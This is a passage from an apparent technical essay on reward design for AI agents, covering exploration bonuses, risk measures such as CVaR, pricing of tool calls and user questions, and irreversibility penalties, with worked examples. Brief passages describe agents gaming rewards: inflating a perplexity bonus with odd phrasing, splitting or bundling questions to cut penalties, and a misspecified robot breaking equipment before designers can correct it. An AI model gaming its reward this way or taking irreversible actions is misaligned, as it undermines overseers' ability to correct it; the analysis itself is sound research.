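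This one-step version still rewards the agent for random noise. Suppose the coin lands heads and the model moves halfway from 0.5 to 1. Its squared error on that toss falls from 0.25 to 0.0625, so the agent receives a reward of 0.19 without getting any better at predicting the next toss. If the model moved only 1 per cent of the way, the reward would be 0.005, so the false reward shrinks only as the model takes smaller steps.

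Comparing separate observations avoids this:

E = (average error on earlier attempts) − (average error on recent attempts)

If the error on some task averaged 0.40 over twenty attempts and 0.25 over the next twenty, the bonus is 0.15. It is zero for a task the agent has mastered and for one it can't improve at. (The table uses the simplest case, the fall in error from one press to the next.)

Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan developed learning progress as a model of curiosity in robots and children. Oudeyer describes a later experiment with a humanoid robot and a ball beyond its reach. A joystick controlled a toy crane that could push the ball, but the robot didn't know this. It couldn't control some of the other objects, including a second robot. The robot set itself goals for moving things and spent its time on the goals where it was improving fastest, so it measured progress in skill instead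 of prediction. It practised moving its hand, which led it to the joystick, then the crane, and within a few hours the ball. If the robot had been rewarded only for moving the ball, its first success would have taken prohibitively long.

Learning progress also has weaknesses. An agent that forgets a skill can earn the bonus again by relearning it. Until the agent starts to improve, a task that needs long practice looks the same as a hopeless one. Progress is also hard to measure because it is a small difference between two noisy averages. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026), a position paper that Schmidhuber co-wrote, mentions WorldLLM, a language-model system that refines written hypotheses about its environment. Plain prediction error worked best in that system, and learning progress did worse because it was hard to estimate.

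Bhaskara and Wang train a second model to estimate how much error will remain when learning is complete, and subtract that from the current error. The bonus is then 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 for the coin and 0.25 − 0 = 0.25 for the first press of the switch. In a small grid world with both learnable and random events, this bonus produced a more accurate model in less time than prediction error, visit counts or random network distillation. But if the second model underestimates the noise, the agent again gets a bonus for watching the television.

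### Random network distillation and information gain

Random network distillation avoids predicting the environment. A neural network with random, fixed settings turns each observation x into a list of numbers, f(x). A second network learns to produce the same numbers, and the bonus is its error:

E = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

Suppose the fixed network outputs (0.3, −0.8) for a new screen and the learner outputs (0.1, −0.2). The bonus is the squared error, 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.40. After training on similar screens, the learner outputs (0.28, −0.75), and the bonus falls to about 0.003. The fixed network's output depends only on the observation, so a coin toss gives almost no bonus once both faces are familiar. A television that kept showing unfamiliar pictures would still attract the agent. The bonus measures familiarity, not understanding, so it can shrink before the agent has learned what a program does.

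Burda and colleagues tested the method on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game with rare rewards. They report that their best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level, while the best earlier methods without human demonstrations or access to the game's internal state had found about half. They divided the bonus by a running estimate of the spread of its returns because the raw error varies greatly between environments and over training.

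Expected information gain is the fall in uncertainty that the agent expects from an action:

E(a) = H(beliefs now) − average H(beliefs after a)

Here H = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the possible states of the world, measures uncertainty in bits. If the switch is equally likely to work always or never, the first press yields 1 bit and later presses yield 0. If the lamp gives the wrong reading 10 per cent of the time, the first press yields 0.53 bits. Flipping a coin that the agent knows to be fair yields 0 bits.

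This bonus fades as the agent becomes certain, even if it is certain of something false. If the agent's list of possible worlds leaves out the true one, the agent may stop exploring too early. The bonus also weights all information equally, so a bit about the lamp counts as much as a bit about whether a customer's files have a backup. The agent also has to maintain and update its beliefs, which takes a lot of computation for anything as complicated as a codebase or a website.

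### The alarm environment

An agent that ignores noise won't necessarily get the most informative experience available. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett tested this mathematically in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (October 2026). For each bonus, they worked out which policies score highest and asked whether another policy would have learned strictly more.

The main example is a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At startup, the agent makes a permanent choice between inspection mode and play mode. Inspection mode reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then switches off a display. Play mode leaves the display on but doesn't reveal whether the alarm will ring. The display responds to buttons with digits and random colours, following a rule the agent already knows. The agent can hear the alarm in both modes.

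Viteri and colleagues consider policy A at least as good as policy B if some procedure can turn A's histories of actions and observations into histories with the same probabilities as B's. The procedure may use random numbers, but the same procedure has to work in every possible world. A may collect data for as long as necessary. If B is not also at least as good as A, then A is strictly better.

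Inspection is strictly better than play. Someone with an inspecting agent's history can copy the alarm readings and generate the display's output from the known rule. Someone with a playing agent's history can't recover the startup answer, because at any finite time silence could mean that the alarm will ring later or that it never will. Any guess is wrong at least half the time in one of the two worlds. A policy that inspects with probability s can achieve an error no smaller than (1 − s)/2, which is 0.2 if it inspects 60 per cent of the time.

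Several bonuses choose play:

- Visit counts favour it because the active display shows more kinds of reading. Take 100 readings after startup, with a silent alarm. In inspection mode they are all the same, and the count bonus totals 18.6. In play mode, half come from the display, and if they split evenly between two new labels the total is about 30. Viteri and colleagues prove that every best policy skips inspection when the bonus is summed over 64 or more steps.
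- Surprise, a form of prediction error, favours play at every discount factor between 0 and 1. The first reading is equally surprising in both modes, but each later colour on the display adds another bit of surprise.
- Empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions can influence what it observes, favours play because the buttons keep changing the digits.

Three other bonuses each fail in a different small example where one action reveals an unknown fact. The maximum occupancy principle rewards varied actions and outcomes, and its best policies take that action only a third of the time. DIAYN rewards distinguishable skills, and its best policies take the revealing action at most half the time. A bonus for visiting states evenly leads the agent to an uninformative state, where it stays.

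Rewards for changes in belief do better here. Viteri and colleagues examined four such rewards, and all of them favour inspection when the discount factor is below 1. A second example, with four unknown bits that are each equally likely to be 0 or 1, shows how the rewards differ. One option reveals all four bits at once, and the other reveals only three, one at a time. In the table, q is the probability of a possible world before an update and p is its probability afterwards. The totals are calculated from the formulas without discounting.

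| Reward for one update | Formula, summed over worlds | All four bits at once | Three bits, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | p log₂(p/q) | 4 | 3 |
| Brier gain | (p − q)² | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Hellinger | (√p − √q)² | 1.50 | 1.76 |
| Absolute change | \|p − q\| | 1.88 | 3 |

Hellinger and absolute change give a larger bonus to the option that reveals less. Learning one bit rules out half the remaining worlds, which is an absolute change of 1 however many worlds are left. Three such steps give a total bonus of 3, but one jump to certainty gives only 1.88. Both measures therefore reward the agent for learning in small steps. For information gain and Brier gain, the expected total depends only on the agent's beliefs at the start and end, so splitting up the evidence doesn't increase it.

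Even information gain can fail to favour inspection if the designer sums it for ever without discounting. Viteri and colleagues assign a 50 per cent chance that the alarm never rings, and halve the probability of a ring with each further tick of delay. After ten silent ticks, the alarm has about a 0.1 per cent chance of ever ringing. Average uncertainty therefore falls towards zero in both modes, and both earn 2 bits in total. With discounting, inspection scores higher because it provides the information sooner.

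Undiscounted information gain and Brier gain reward every strict improvement in exploration when there is a finite list of possible worlds, each given some probability. Viteri and colleagues also construct a score that rewards every strict improvement for any set of worlds. This score is 1 minus a weighted sum of the errors in reproducing many different histories. No algorithm can calculate it in general. In their tests on small problems, simplified versions did not consistently beat Brier gain.

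These results hold for exact optima, but training may never find the best policy, and an agent may see plenty of useful evidence during training that its final policy wouldn't collect. The criterion also doesn't account for whether information is useful for the task. A designer can still use the alarm as a quick test of a proposed bonus. If a measure scores the display higher under unlimited optimisation, it is unlikely to be a reliable measure of learning in a harder environment.

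### Bonuses for language models

Researchers have tried many of these measures on language models. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists bonuses for uncertain outputs, count-style bonuses for answers, random network distillation, and scores for how much an output differs in meaning from others.

Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, applied random network distillation to models that solve maths problems. These models are not agents, but the experiment isolates the effect of the bonus. The reward was

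correctness + 0.5 × novelty (if correct) − a penalty for overlong answers

with correctness worth 1 or −1. As in *LexiHorizon*, a wrong answer earns no bonus. The condition also ensures that every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one, whatever the weight.

The study compared adding the bonus to a model's own reward with giving it to a separate explorer. In the second design, a filter kept the explorer's shortest correct solution to each problem, up to 500 in all. A student model learned from these solutions, then trained with a reward for correctness alone. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on five maths benchmarks. All four designs used the same number of reinforcement-learning steps.

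| Model | No bonus | Bonus in the model's own reward | Separate explorer, one round | Separate explorers, repeated rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 45.6 | 45.1 | 48.9 | 51.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.6 | 62.2 | 64.7 | 66.5 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 29.6 | 29.2 | 32.2 | 34.8 |

Adding the bonus directly lowered accuracy slightly in all three models. It also lowered scores on general tests below their level before this training, because the reward covered only maths and couldn't correct damage elsewhere. The separate explorer helped, but only with both the filtering and the student's further training.

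An exploration bonus can also depend on what an agent finds. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) describes an agent that retrieves documents to answer questions. Its reward was task success plus 0.1 if no other attempt in the batch had retrieved the same set of paragraphs. The agent trained without the bonus gained more new abilities, but the comparison is weak because a hardware conflict stopped the bonus run at step 700 of 1,000. The untrained model already tried 40 to 45 different sequences of searches per problem, which left little for the bonus to add.

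Amayuelas and colleagues object that several "curiosity" bonuses for language models score the model's own text. One rewards perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns its own response a lower probability. A model can earn this bonus by phrasing an answer strangely, without learning anything about its environment. The objection also applies to the maths experiment, although a maths problem has no environment to investigate. For an agent that uses tools, a designer should calculate the bonus from what the tools return.

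Simply telling an agent to explore doesn't work reliably either. Hua, Yue and Ren (2026), in *Learning to Explore*, tried this on phone-control tasks with four training methods and three sizes of model, and success fell in 8 of the 12 combinations. They then trained agents with a reward for exploring only when it would help:

R = task success + α₁ × correct format + α₂ × E

E = max{q(e, m | s), γ² q(e, m + s′ | s)}

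At each step the agent writes an exploration plan e and a memory m of what it has found. A separate model, q, estimates how likely that plan and memory would be in a successful run from state s. The second term adds the newly observed state s′ to the memory. Suppose γ is 0.9 and s′ is a new page that would raise q from 0.3 to 0.6. The second term is then 0.9² × 0.6 ≈ 0.49, which is more than 0.3, so looking at the page raises the reward. If the agent's memory already scored 0.5, the page would add nothing, because 0.49 is less than 0.5.

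The largest model that Hua and colleagues trained succeeded on 76.0 per cent of tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, compared with 61.3 per cent for the best of four other training methods. The corresponding figures were 65.6 and 47.7 per cent on WebShop, a simulated online shop, 82.1 and 61.8 per cent on phone tasks, and 64.3 and 55.6 per cent on desktop tasks. These gains come from the whole method, which, besides rewarding exploration, taught agents to return to the previous screen and compared exploratory steps separately from other steps. Removing the exploration reward significantly lowered performance in every environment. Teaching agents to go back works only where their actions can be reversed, which limits where the method applies.

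An agent can also find something useful without using it. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) reports tests with solutions planted in an agent's environment. Even under the best conditions tested, agents that discovered a solution ignored it in most runs. Those agents would still have received the full bonus for new observations.

### Penalising repetition instead

Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, penalize repeated observations instead of giving the usual bonus for new ones. Their agent loses 1/40 of the success reward whenever a step returns text it has already seen in the same episode, so twenty such steps cancel half the reward for success, before discounting. The penalty targets agents that repeat a failed command or go back and forth between the same two places.

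If every episode had the same length, a penalty of 1/40 per repeated observation would be equivalent to a bonus of 1/40 per new one. With L observations, of which U are different, the total penalty is (L − U)/40, so for a fixed L, each additional new observation reduces the penalty by 1/40. The designs differ when an agent can finish early. Suppose one agent completes the task after 10 observations and another after 30, all of them new. The penalty is zero for both, but the bonus would give them 0.25 and 0.75, which rewards the slower agent for wandering.

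Dupty and colleagues trained two small agents in ALFWorld for 100 steps with identical settings except for the penalty. In rooms that neither had seen in training, the penalty cut repeated observations from 61.8 to 36.6 per cent of steps. The penalised agent found the object it needed in 85.9 per cent of episodes, compared with 64.8 per cent for the other agent. With longer training, the penalised agent completed 94.5 per cent of tasks in unseen rooms, compared with 82.8 per cent for a leading alternative method that they retrained. This comparison also changes the training algorithm, so it doesn't measure the effect of the penalty alone.

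Exact text matching suits ALFWorld, which describes the same situation in the same words. If another environment put timestamps in its messages, every repeated message would look new and the penalty would never apply. I worry more about the opposite error, penalizing useful repetition. An agent that checks again that a backup exists before deleting the original gets the same message and is penalized for checking. A designer should exempt such checks, along with waiting for a slow job to finish.

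For a language-model agent, it makes sense to train without a bonus first and look at the failures. If the agent keeps repeating the same actions, a repetition penalty directly addresses this. If it succeeds but always in the same way, a novelty bonus for a separate explorer is a better choice than one in the agent's own reward. If it fails because it doesn't check important facts, the designer can list those facts and reward information gain only about them. Each option still needs a weight and a test of whether it draws the agent or explorer toward hazards, since none of them distinguishes safe novelty from dangerous novelty.

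## Measuring risk and cost

People use the word "risk" for the chance that something goes wrong, for how much outcomes vary, and for how bad the worst outcomes are. A policy can look safe on one of these and dangerous on another, so a designer has to choose a measure for the risk term before choosing its weight. Cost is easier to measure, because an agent spends time and money on every run. But someone still has to assign a value to things that have no market price, such as a user's attention.

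### The chance of failure

The simplest measure is the probability that a defined failure happens at some point in a run. If step k fails with probability pₖ and the steps are independent, it is

R = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Srivastava and colleagues use this formula for their robots, where pₖ is the believed chance that a square of the map holds a hazard, multiplied by the chance that the hazard destroys the robot. For a software agent, if each of ten commands has a 2 per cent chance of corrupting a database, the chance of corruption is 18 per cent. Adding the chances gives 20 per cent, which is close, but over 100 commands the sum is 200 per cent and the correct figure is 87 per cent.

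Independence can also be a bad assumption. If any of the commands will corrupt the database when the agent has loaded the wrong configuration file, but not otherwise, and the agent loads the wrong file in 2 per cent of runs, then running ten commands carries the same 2 per cent risk as running one.

This measure ignores severity. Losing one log file and losing every customer record count the same if the designer calls both failures. It also gives rare failures very little weight. Srivastava and colleagues tried replacing the probability p with exp(−(−ln p)^α), a curve from behavioural economics. At α = 0.5, a 1 per cent chance counts as about 12 per cent. This changes only how the robot ranks the paths, not its probability estimates.

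### Spread and the worst outcomes

Skalse and Abate give the example of a policy that reliably earns 5 and another that earns 11 or nothing with equal probability. The gamble averages 5.5, but a designer may well prefer the sure 5. Mean minus variance expresses this preference by subtracting a multiple of the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean:

mean(G) − k × variance(G)

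where G is the return. The gamble's variance is 30.25, so the sure 5 scores higher if k is above 0.5 / 30.25, or about 0.017.

Exponential utility gives each run a score of

U = 1 − e^(αC)

and averages the scores. C is the run's total cost, and a larger α means more aversion to risk. Each further unit of cost lowers the score more than the last. The designer has to apply the curve to the whole run, since no ordinary step-by-step reward can express it.

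Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average cost over the worst fraction q of runs. It is the lowest value that this expression takes for any threshold t:

t + mean(max(C − t, 0)) / q

The best threshold is the cost that separates the worst runs from the rest.

Suppose policy X always costs 1, while policy Y costs 60 with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing. The worst 5 per cent of Y's runs consist of the 1 per cent that cost 60 and another 4 per cent that cost nothing, so their average cost is 0.01 × 60 / 0.05 = 12.

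| Measure (lower is better) | X | Y | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 1 | 0.6 | Y |
| Chance of a cost above 50 | 0 | 0.01 | X |
| Average cost + 0.1 × variance | 1 | 4.16 | X |
| Sure cost with the same exponential utility, α = 0.05 | 1 | 3.49 | X |
| 95th percentile of cost | 1 | 0 | Y |
| Average over the worst 5 per cent | 1 | 12 | X |

The 95th percentile is common in reports on software performance, but here it makes Y appear to cost nothing. It shows where the worst 5 per cent of runs begin but not how bad they get.

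Variance has a different fault in that it penalises unexpectedly good outcomes. Suppose that in 99 per cent of runs policy Z costs 1, and in the rest it earns 59. Z never does worse than X, but its variance is 35.64, the same as Y's. At k = 0.1, Z therefore scores 3.96 against X's 1, and the agent picks X for its lower score.

CVaR avoids that fault, but it hides differences among the worst runs because it averages over them. A policy that costs 12 in 5 per cent of runs has the same CVaR and the same average cost as Y. If a loss of 60 would close the business and a loss of 12 would not, the designer should average over a smaller fraction of runs. Over the worst 1 per cent, Y's CVaR is 60 and the other policy's is 12.

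The designer also has to avoid counting the same loss twice. If another term already includes the average cost, the risk term should contain only the excess over that average, which is 12 − 0.6 = 11.4 for Y and 0 for X. Y's average cost is 0.4 lower, so X becomes the better choice when the risk weight exceeds 0.4 / 11.4, or about 0.035.

### Why rare disasters are hard to estimate

All these measures except the percentile depend on Y's rare loss, which a test can miss. There is a 37 per cent chance that the loss never occurs in 100 runs, in which case Y appears to have no loss, no variance and no bad tail.

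CVaR makes especially poor use of the data, because at 5 per cent it depends on only five of the 100 runs. The estimate for Y is 0 with probability 37 per cent, 12 with probability 37 per cent, and 24 with probability 18 per cent. A designer who runs the test once has only slightly more than a one-in-three chance of getting the right answer.

Estimating a failure probability takes less information, because the designer only has to count failures, but it still takes many runs. If n independent runs produce no failures, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Showing that a disaster happens less than once in 10,000 runs therefore takes about 30,000 runs without one.

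Exponential utility is the most sensitive to events that nobody has seen. If Y also had a one-in-a-billion chance of costing 600, its average cost would rise by less than 0.000001 and its CVaR by about 0.00001. But at α = 0.05, its equivalent sure cost would rise from 3.5 to 186. The agent's behaviour would then depend on the designer's guess about extremely rare, large costs.

Splitting a disaster into stages and testing each stage separately can reduce the number of runs needed. If the agent selects the wrong database once in 200 runs and restoring a backup fails once in 500 attempts, permanent loss should happen about once in 100,000 runs. This estimate holds only if the stages are independent, and they may not be, since a single storage fault could both cause the agent to select the wrong database and ruin the backup.

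### Risk from chance and risk from ignorance

*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) distinguishes aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from variability in events themselves, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. More data reduces only the epistemic kind.

Suppose a well-tested script fails at random in one run out of five. An untried script either always works or always fails, and the agent thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that it always fails. The next run of either script has a 20 per cent chance of failing. Running the tested script again teaches the agent almost nothing, but one run of the untried script shows whether it works.

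A penalty on the spread of outcomes is the same for both scripts. If a failure costs 10 and the penalty is the square of the cost, the average penalty for each is 0.2 × 10² = 20. *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019) isolates the effect of ignorance by averaging the results within each possible world, applying the penalty to that average, and then averaging over the worlds. The tested script has only one possible world, with an average cost of 2, so its penalty is 2² = 4. The untried script has an average cost of 0 in one possible world and 10 in the other, so its penalty is 0.8 × 0² + 0.2 × 10² = 20.

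Ignorance is also what an exploration bonus rewards. The agent would learn something by running the untried script, so the bonus attracts it, while a cautious penalty repels it for the same reason. Suppose the designer measures both with one number, σ, the uncertainty about an action's value:

score = expected value + bσ − rσ = expected value + (b − r)σ

The agent's behavior depends only on the difference between the weights. An agent with b = 0.6 and r = 0.5 behaves exactly like one with b = 0.1 and no risk penalty. A designer reading the formula may think it contains a strong safeguard, even though the bonus has cancelled it.

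Some agents are built to treat epistemic uncertainty as a reason to explore, and others to treat it as a reason for caution. Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause (2020), in *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning*, note that most model-based agents separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty when they learn a model of the world, but ignore the difference when they choose a policy. Their agent plans as if the epistemic uncertainty will resolve in its favour, which made learning significantly faster in tasks that penalise actions. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes an agent that takes the most probable models that together cover, say, 95 per cent of its beliefs, and maximises reward under the worst of them. The paper adapts an earlier agent that assumed the best model in order to encourage exploration, and assuming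 the worst model discourages novelty instead.

*Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) computes an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate from the same range of plausible predictions. If an untried script is worth 0.6, give or take 0.5, the optimistic estimate is 1.1 and the pessimistic one is 0.1. An agent using the optimistic estimate would choose the script over a familiar option worth 0.7, while an agent using the pessimistic estimate would choose the familiar option.

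Some planners combine the two approaches. *Partially Observable Task and Motion Planning with Uncertainty and Risk Awareness* (2024) describes a robot planner that can choose which outcome of an action to assume, but incurs a penalty for assuming an unlikely one. Without the penalty, it would produce plans that work only if unlikely outcomes occur.

A designer who wants both an exploration bonus and an uncertainty penalty should attach them to different unknowns. For example, the bonus can reward the agent for learning whether a script frees disk space, and the penalty can apply to its uncertainty about whether the script destroys files. The weights then no longer cancel, although one action may still receive both the bonus and the penalty.

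### A tool-use score that subtracts uncertainty

The controller that Liu and colleagues built for answering questions with tools shows how hard it can be to tell which way an uncertainty term pushes. At each step it chooses between responding, retrieving documents, calling a tool, verifying and stopping. Each action's score is

U = gain − λ₁ × step cost − λ₂ × uncertainty − λ₃ × redundancy

Here, uncertainty means doubt about whether the agent has enough evidence, and it is subtracted to keep the agent from stopping too early. Suppose stopping has a gain of 0.5, no cost and an uncertainty of 0.6, while retrieving has a gain of 0.4, a cost of 0.2 and an uncertainty of 0.1. With λ₁ at 1 and no redundancy, the agent stops if λ₂ is below 0.6 and retrieves if it is above. Subtracting uncertainty therefore encourages the agent to gather information. But if the language model gave the higher uncertainty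 to retrieving, because it couldn't tell what the search would return, subtracting uncertainty would discourage searching.

Liu and colleagues tested the controller on 200 questions that require combining facts from several documents, and removed the terms one at a time:

| Version | Answer quality | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Full score | 0.238 | 1,273 |
| Without uncertainty | 0.249 | 1,670 |
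| Without redundancy | 0.244 | 1,793 |
| Without gain | 0.262 | 2,717 |

Removing the uncertainty term made the runs 31 per cent longer, whereas they should have become shorter if the term had mainly prevented early stopping. On balance, the term seems to have discouraged further steps, the opposite of its stated purpose. This is plausible because the model's estimates of its own uncertainty were close to noise.

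The cost term, which penalised steps by default, also had an unexpected effect. When it penalised tokens instead, answer quality rose by 0.02, but token use also rose by about 1 per cent. A stricter redundancy check, which compared the meaning of actions instead of their exact text, cut tokens by 10.6 per cent at the same quality, but the comparison made each question take 18 per cent longer. Whether the check reduces total cost depends on the prices of tokens and time.

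### Pricing tool calls

The plainest cost term is a price list, with a fixed charge for each kind of action. Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, use a discount instead. A right answer earns 1, and each check multiplies this by a factor below 1. An agent should then look something up if

(chance of being right afterwards) × γ ≥ chance of being right now

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and an 80 per cent chance of being right after the search, searching is worthwhile if the agent's current chance of being right is 72 per cent or less. With a fixed penalty of 0.1 per search, the limit would be 70 per cent. The two methods differ more when the agent fails. A wrong answer earns 0 under the discount however many searches came before it, so an agent that expects to fail has no reason to limit its searches, whereas a fixed penalty still lowers its score with each one.

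Both rules depend on an accurate estimate of the agent's chance of being right. Ding and colleagues asked a model to rate its confidence on factual questions and found an average calibration error of 0.618, on a scale where 0 is perfect. Rescaling these confidence ratings against past results reduced the error to 0.029.

Telling a model what a tool costs does not reliably control how it uses the tool. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, gave seven models a web search or a calculator. The models responded unevenly to information about cost, sometimes in the wrong direction, and often exceeded explicit budgets. When GPT-OSS-120B already described a subject accurately from memory, searching made its answer worse in 32 per cent of cases. GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 on the same task without searching and 0.86 when it always searched. With hindsight, searching on the right 39 per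 cent of questions would have given 0.94. A high price would suppress useful searches along with the rest, so estimating each search's value matters at least as much as setting the price.

### Pricing questions to the user

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, have an agent ask a question only if

(expected value of acting after the answer) − (expected value of acting now) > price

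If an agent is 70 per cent sure which of two flights the user wants, and a right choice is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, then an answer that settles the matter is worth 0.3. If the penalty for asking is 0.05, the agent should ask. If a right choice is worth 10, the answer is worth 3, so the same fixed penalty can be used for both small and large decisions. *CAPTURE* (2026) allows for misleading answers. The expected loss from always asking is then the penalty plus the answer's error rate. If both are 0.05, always asking beats never asking when the agent would otherwise be wrong more than 10 per cent of the time.

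Published reward schemes differ in how they penalize an agent's questions. *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025) adds 0.05 to the reward if all questions are easy to answer, and subtracts 0.1 for each question of medium effort and 0.5 for each of high effort. An agent could therefore reduce its penalty by 0.1 by splitting one high-effort question into four medium-effort ones. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) subtracts 0.03 per turn in one setting and 0.30 for a malformed question. An agent penalized per message could do the opposite and pack several questions into one message.

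*Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian et al., 2026) scores each message's demand on attention as 1 unit, plus up to 1 for being hard to read and up to 1 for being unnecessary. A clear question about a fact the agent could have looked up might score 1 + 0.2 + 0.9 = 2.1 units. When two conversations contained the same number of questions, human judges who saw a difference found the one with the higher score more tiring 75 per cent of the time.

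If the objective gives too little weight to the user's attention, the agent asks questions that barely help. Zhang and colleagues tested eight models on customer-service tasks with simulated users. Questions after the third added 1.8 points of task reward (out of 100) per unit of attention, about half the average for all questions. Limiting the agents to three questions was worthwhile for a user who would give up more than about two points of reward to save one unit of attention.

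If the penalty for asking questions is too high, the agent guesses instead. Capping agents at one question cut attention cost by 73 per cent, but they kept only 49 per cent of the reward that asking had added. They kept 86 per cent of their total reward because they could do much of the work without asking. The right penalty also depends on the model. On telecom support tasks, GPT-6-Astra gained 31.9 points from an average of 1.6 questions, while GPT-4.1 gained 5.5 points from an average of 5.7 questions.

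*Pareto-Dominant Clarification* (Rajput and Vogelstein, 2026) found a similar pattern when training a small coding model on incomplete instructions. The researchers set a budget for the average number of questions and let training adjust the penalty per question to meet it, because a fixed penalty would need retuning for each budget. The untrained model asked 0.86 questions per problem and passed 69 per cent of the tests. With budgets of 0 and 0.25, the trained models did worse than the untrained one. With a budget of 0.75, the better of two runs passed 76 per cent and asked 0.78 questions. Budgets above 1 brought no further gain. Training also improved the model's coding, so better questions explain only part of the improvement. The researchers counted each separate request within a message to close the bundling loophole.

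Dong and colleagues directly varied the penalty for each question in a guessing game that mixed animals, worth 1, with medical diagnoses, worth 10. The best simple rule was to ask until 90 per cent confident when the penalty was 0.01, and never to ask when it was 0.20. Their controller beat the simple rules at penalties up to 0.05 but lost at 0.10 and 0.20. At 0.20 it scored −0.96, while asking nothing would have scored 0, so it was overvaluing the answers.

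An agent also asks questions to get permission, and a penalty large enough to stop unnecessary questions may also stop it from checking before it deletes something. Zhang and colleagues exempt identity checks and the confirmations that a service's rules require. A designer can also exempt requests for any approval the agent needs from the user, so that skipping the request doesn't reduce the penalty.

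## Measuring irreversibility

A risk term measures the harm an agent expects to cause. Beyond that harm, an agent that takes an irreversible action loses the chance to learn more before committing itself. That loss can be large even when the action looks worthwhile on average.

### The value of finding out first

Suppose an agent gains 1 by deleting some old files, but there is a 5 per cent chance that somebody still needs them and the agent also loses 10. Deleting is worth 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 on average and keeping the files is worth 0, so if these are the only options, the agent should delete. Now suppose the agent can first check whether anyone needs the files, at a penalty of 0.2. It will delete them 95 per cent of the time and keep them otherwise, so checking first is worth 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 − 0.2 = 0.75 on average.

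The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, made this argument about land. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates it with two periods. A developer can build on a site now or wait. Building is permanent, and before the second period the developer will learn which use of the site is worth more. The gain from being able to use that knowledge is the option value:

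option value = average of (the best choice in each case) − (the best choice for the average case)

For the files this is 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45, so the agent should give up as much as 0.45 to make the check. Option value is never negative, because someone who has learned the facts can still do what they would have done without them. It also doesn't depend on risk aversion. Fisher admits that he and generations of other cost-benefit analysts ignored it by replacing uncertain future benefits with their averages.

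An OECD text on cost-benefit analysis lists irreversibility, uncertainty and an opportunity to learn as the three conditions for this value to arise. If the files have a backup and restoring them reduces the loss from 10 to 1, deleting at once is worth 0.95, and checking isn't worth the 0.2 it takes. If the chance that somebody needs the files is only 1 per cent, the check is worth 0.09, again less than it takes. The check is worth most, 0.9, when the chance is 10 per cent and the agent would otherwise be indifferent between deleting and keeping the files. These figures assume an all-or-nothing choice. *Information and the concept of option value* shows that some of the theory's conclusions need changing when the developer can build on part of the site.

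### When a separate penalty helps

A planner that considers the check and predicts its results correctly will value the plan at 0.75 without any irreversibility penalty. Adding a penalty counts the same loss twice. With a penalty of 0.8 on every deletion, checking first is worth 0.95 × (1 − 0.8) − 0.2 = −0.01, where the 0.2 is the deduction for the check. The agent therefore leaves the disk full, although it could have checked and found that the files were almost certainly useless.

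The penalty protects against mistakes by a planner with a wrong model or a short horizon. Suppose the agent believes there is a 1 per cent chance that somebody needs the files, when the real chance is 5 per cent. It values deleting without checking at 0.9 and checking first at 0.79, so it doesn't check. A flat penalty on deletion doesn't correct this, because it applies to both plans. The agent keeps deleting unchecked files until the penalty reaches 0.9, and above that it does nothing. If the penalty applies only to files that the agent hasn't checked, anything above 0.11 makes it check. The exemption for checked files should require evidence that nobody needs them, not just permission to delete them.

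A planner may also fail to foresee that its designers will learn something. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) gives the example of a factory robot with a badly specified reward. The designers can correct the reward once they see the robot misbehave, but if it has already broken expensive equipment, the correction won't undo the damage. The designers don't know in advance what they left out of the reward, so they need a measure of irreversibility that works without a list of valuable things.

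### Four measures in one corridor

In an invented example, an agent is in a corridor of four cells, numbered from left to right and closed at both ends. The agent starts in cell 1, a box is in cell 2, and the task is to reach cell 2. The agent can push the box but not pull it. A gentle push moves the box to cell 3 and has a task value of 0.9. A hard shove is slightly quicker, sends the box to cell 4, against the wall, and has a task value of 1.

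A state consists of the agent's position and the box's. The agent can reach six states from the start: one with the box in cell 2, two with it in cell 3 and three with it in cell 4. It can still reach five after the push and three after the shove. The agent can't reverse either move, but the shove makes more states unreachable.

| Measure | Do nothing | Gentle push | Hard shove |
|---|---|---|---|
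| Unreachability (penalty) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Relative reachability (penalty) | 0 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Attainable utility (penalty) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Future tasks (reward) | 1 | 0.83 | 0.50 |

All four measures depend on how easily the agent can get from one state to another. The reachability of state y from state x is

R(x; y) = γᴺ

where N is the number of steps on the fastest route and γ is a discount factor. If there is no route, R is 0. The table uses γ = 1, so every state within reach counts as 1. With γ = 0.9, a state three steps away would count as 0.73, and the measures would also penalise changes that are merely slow to reverse.

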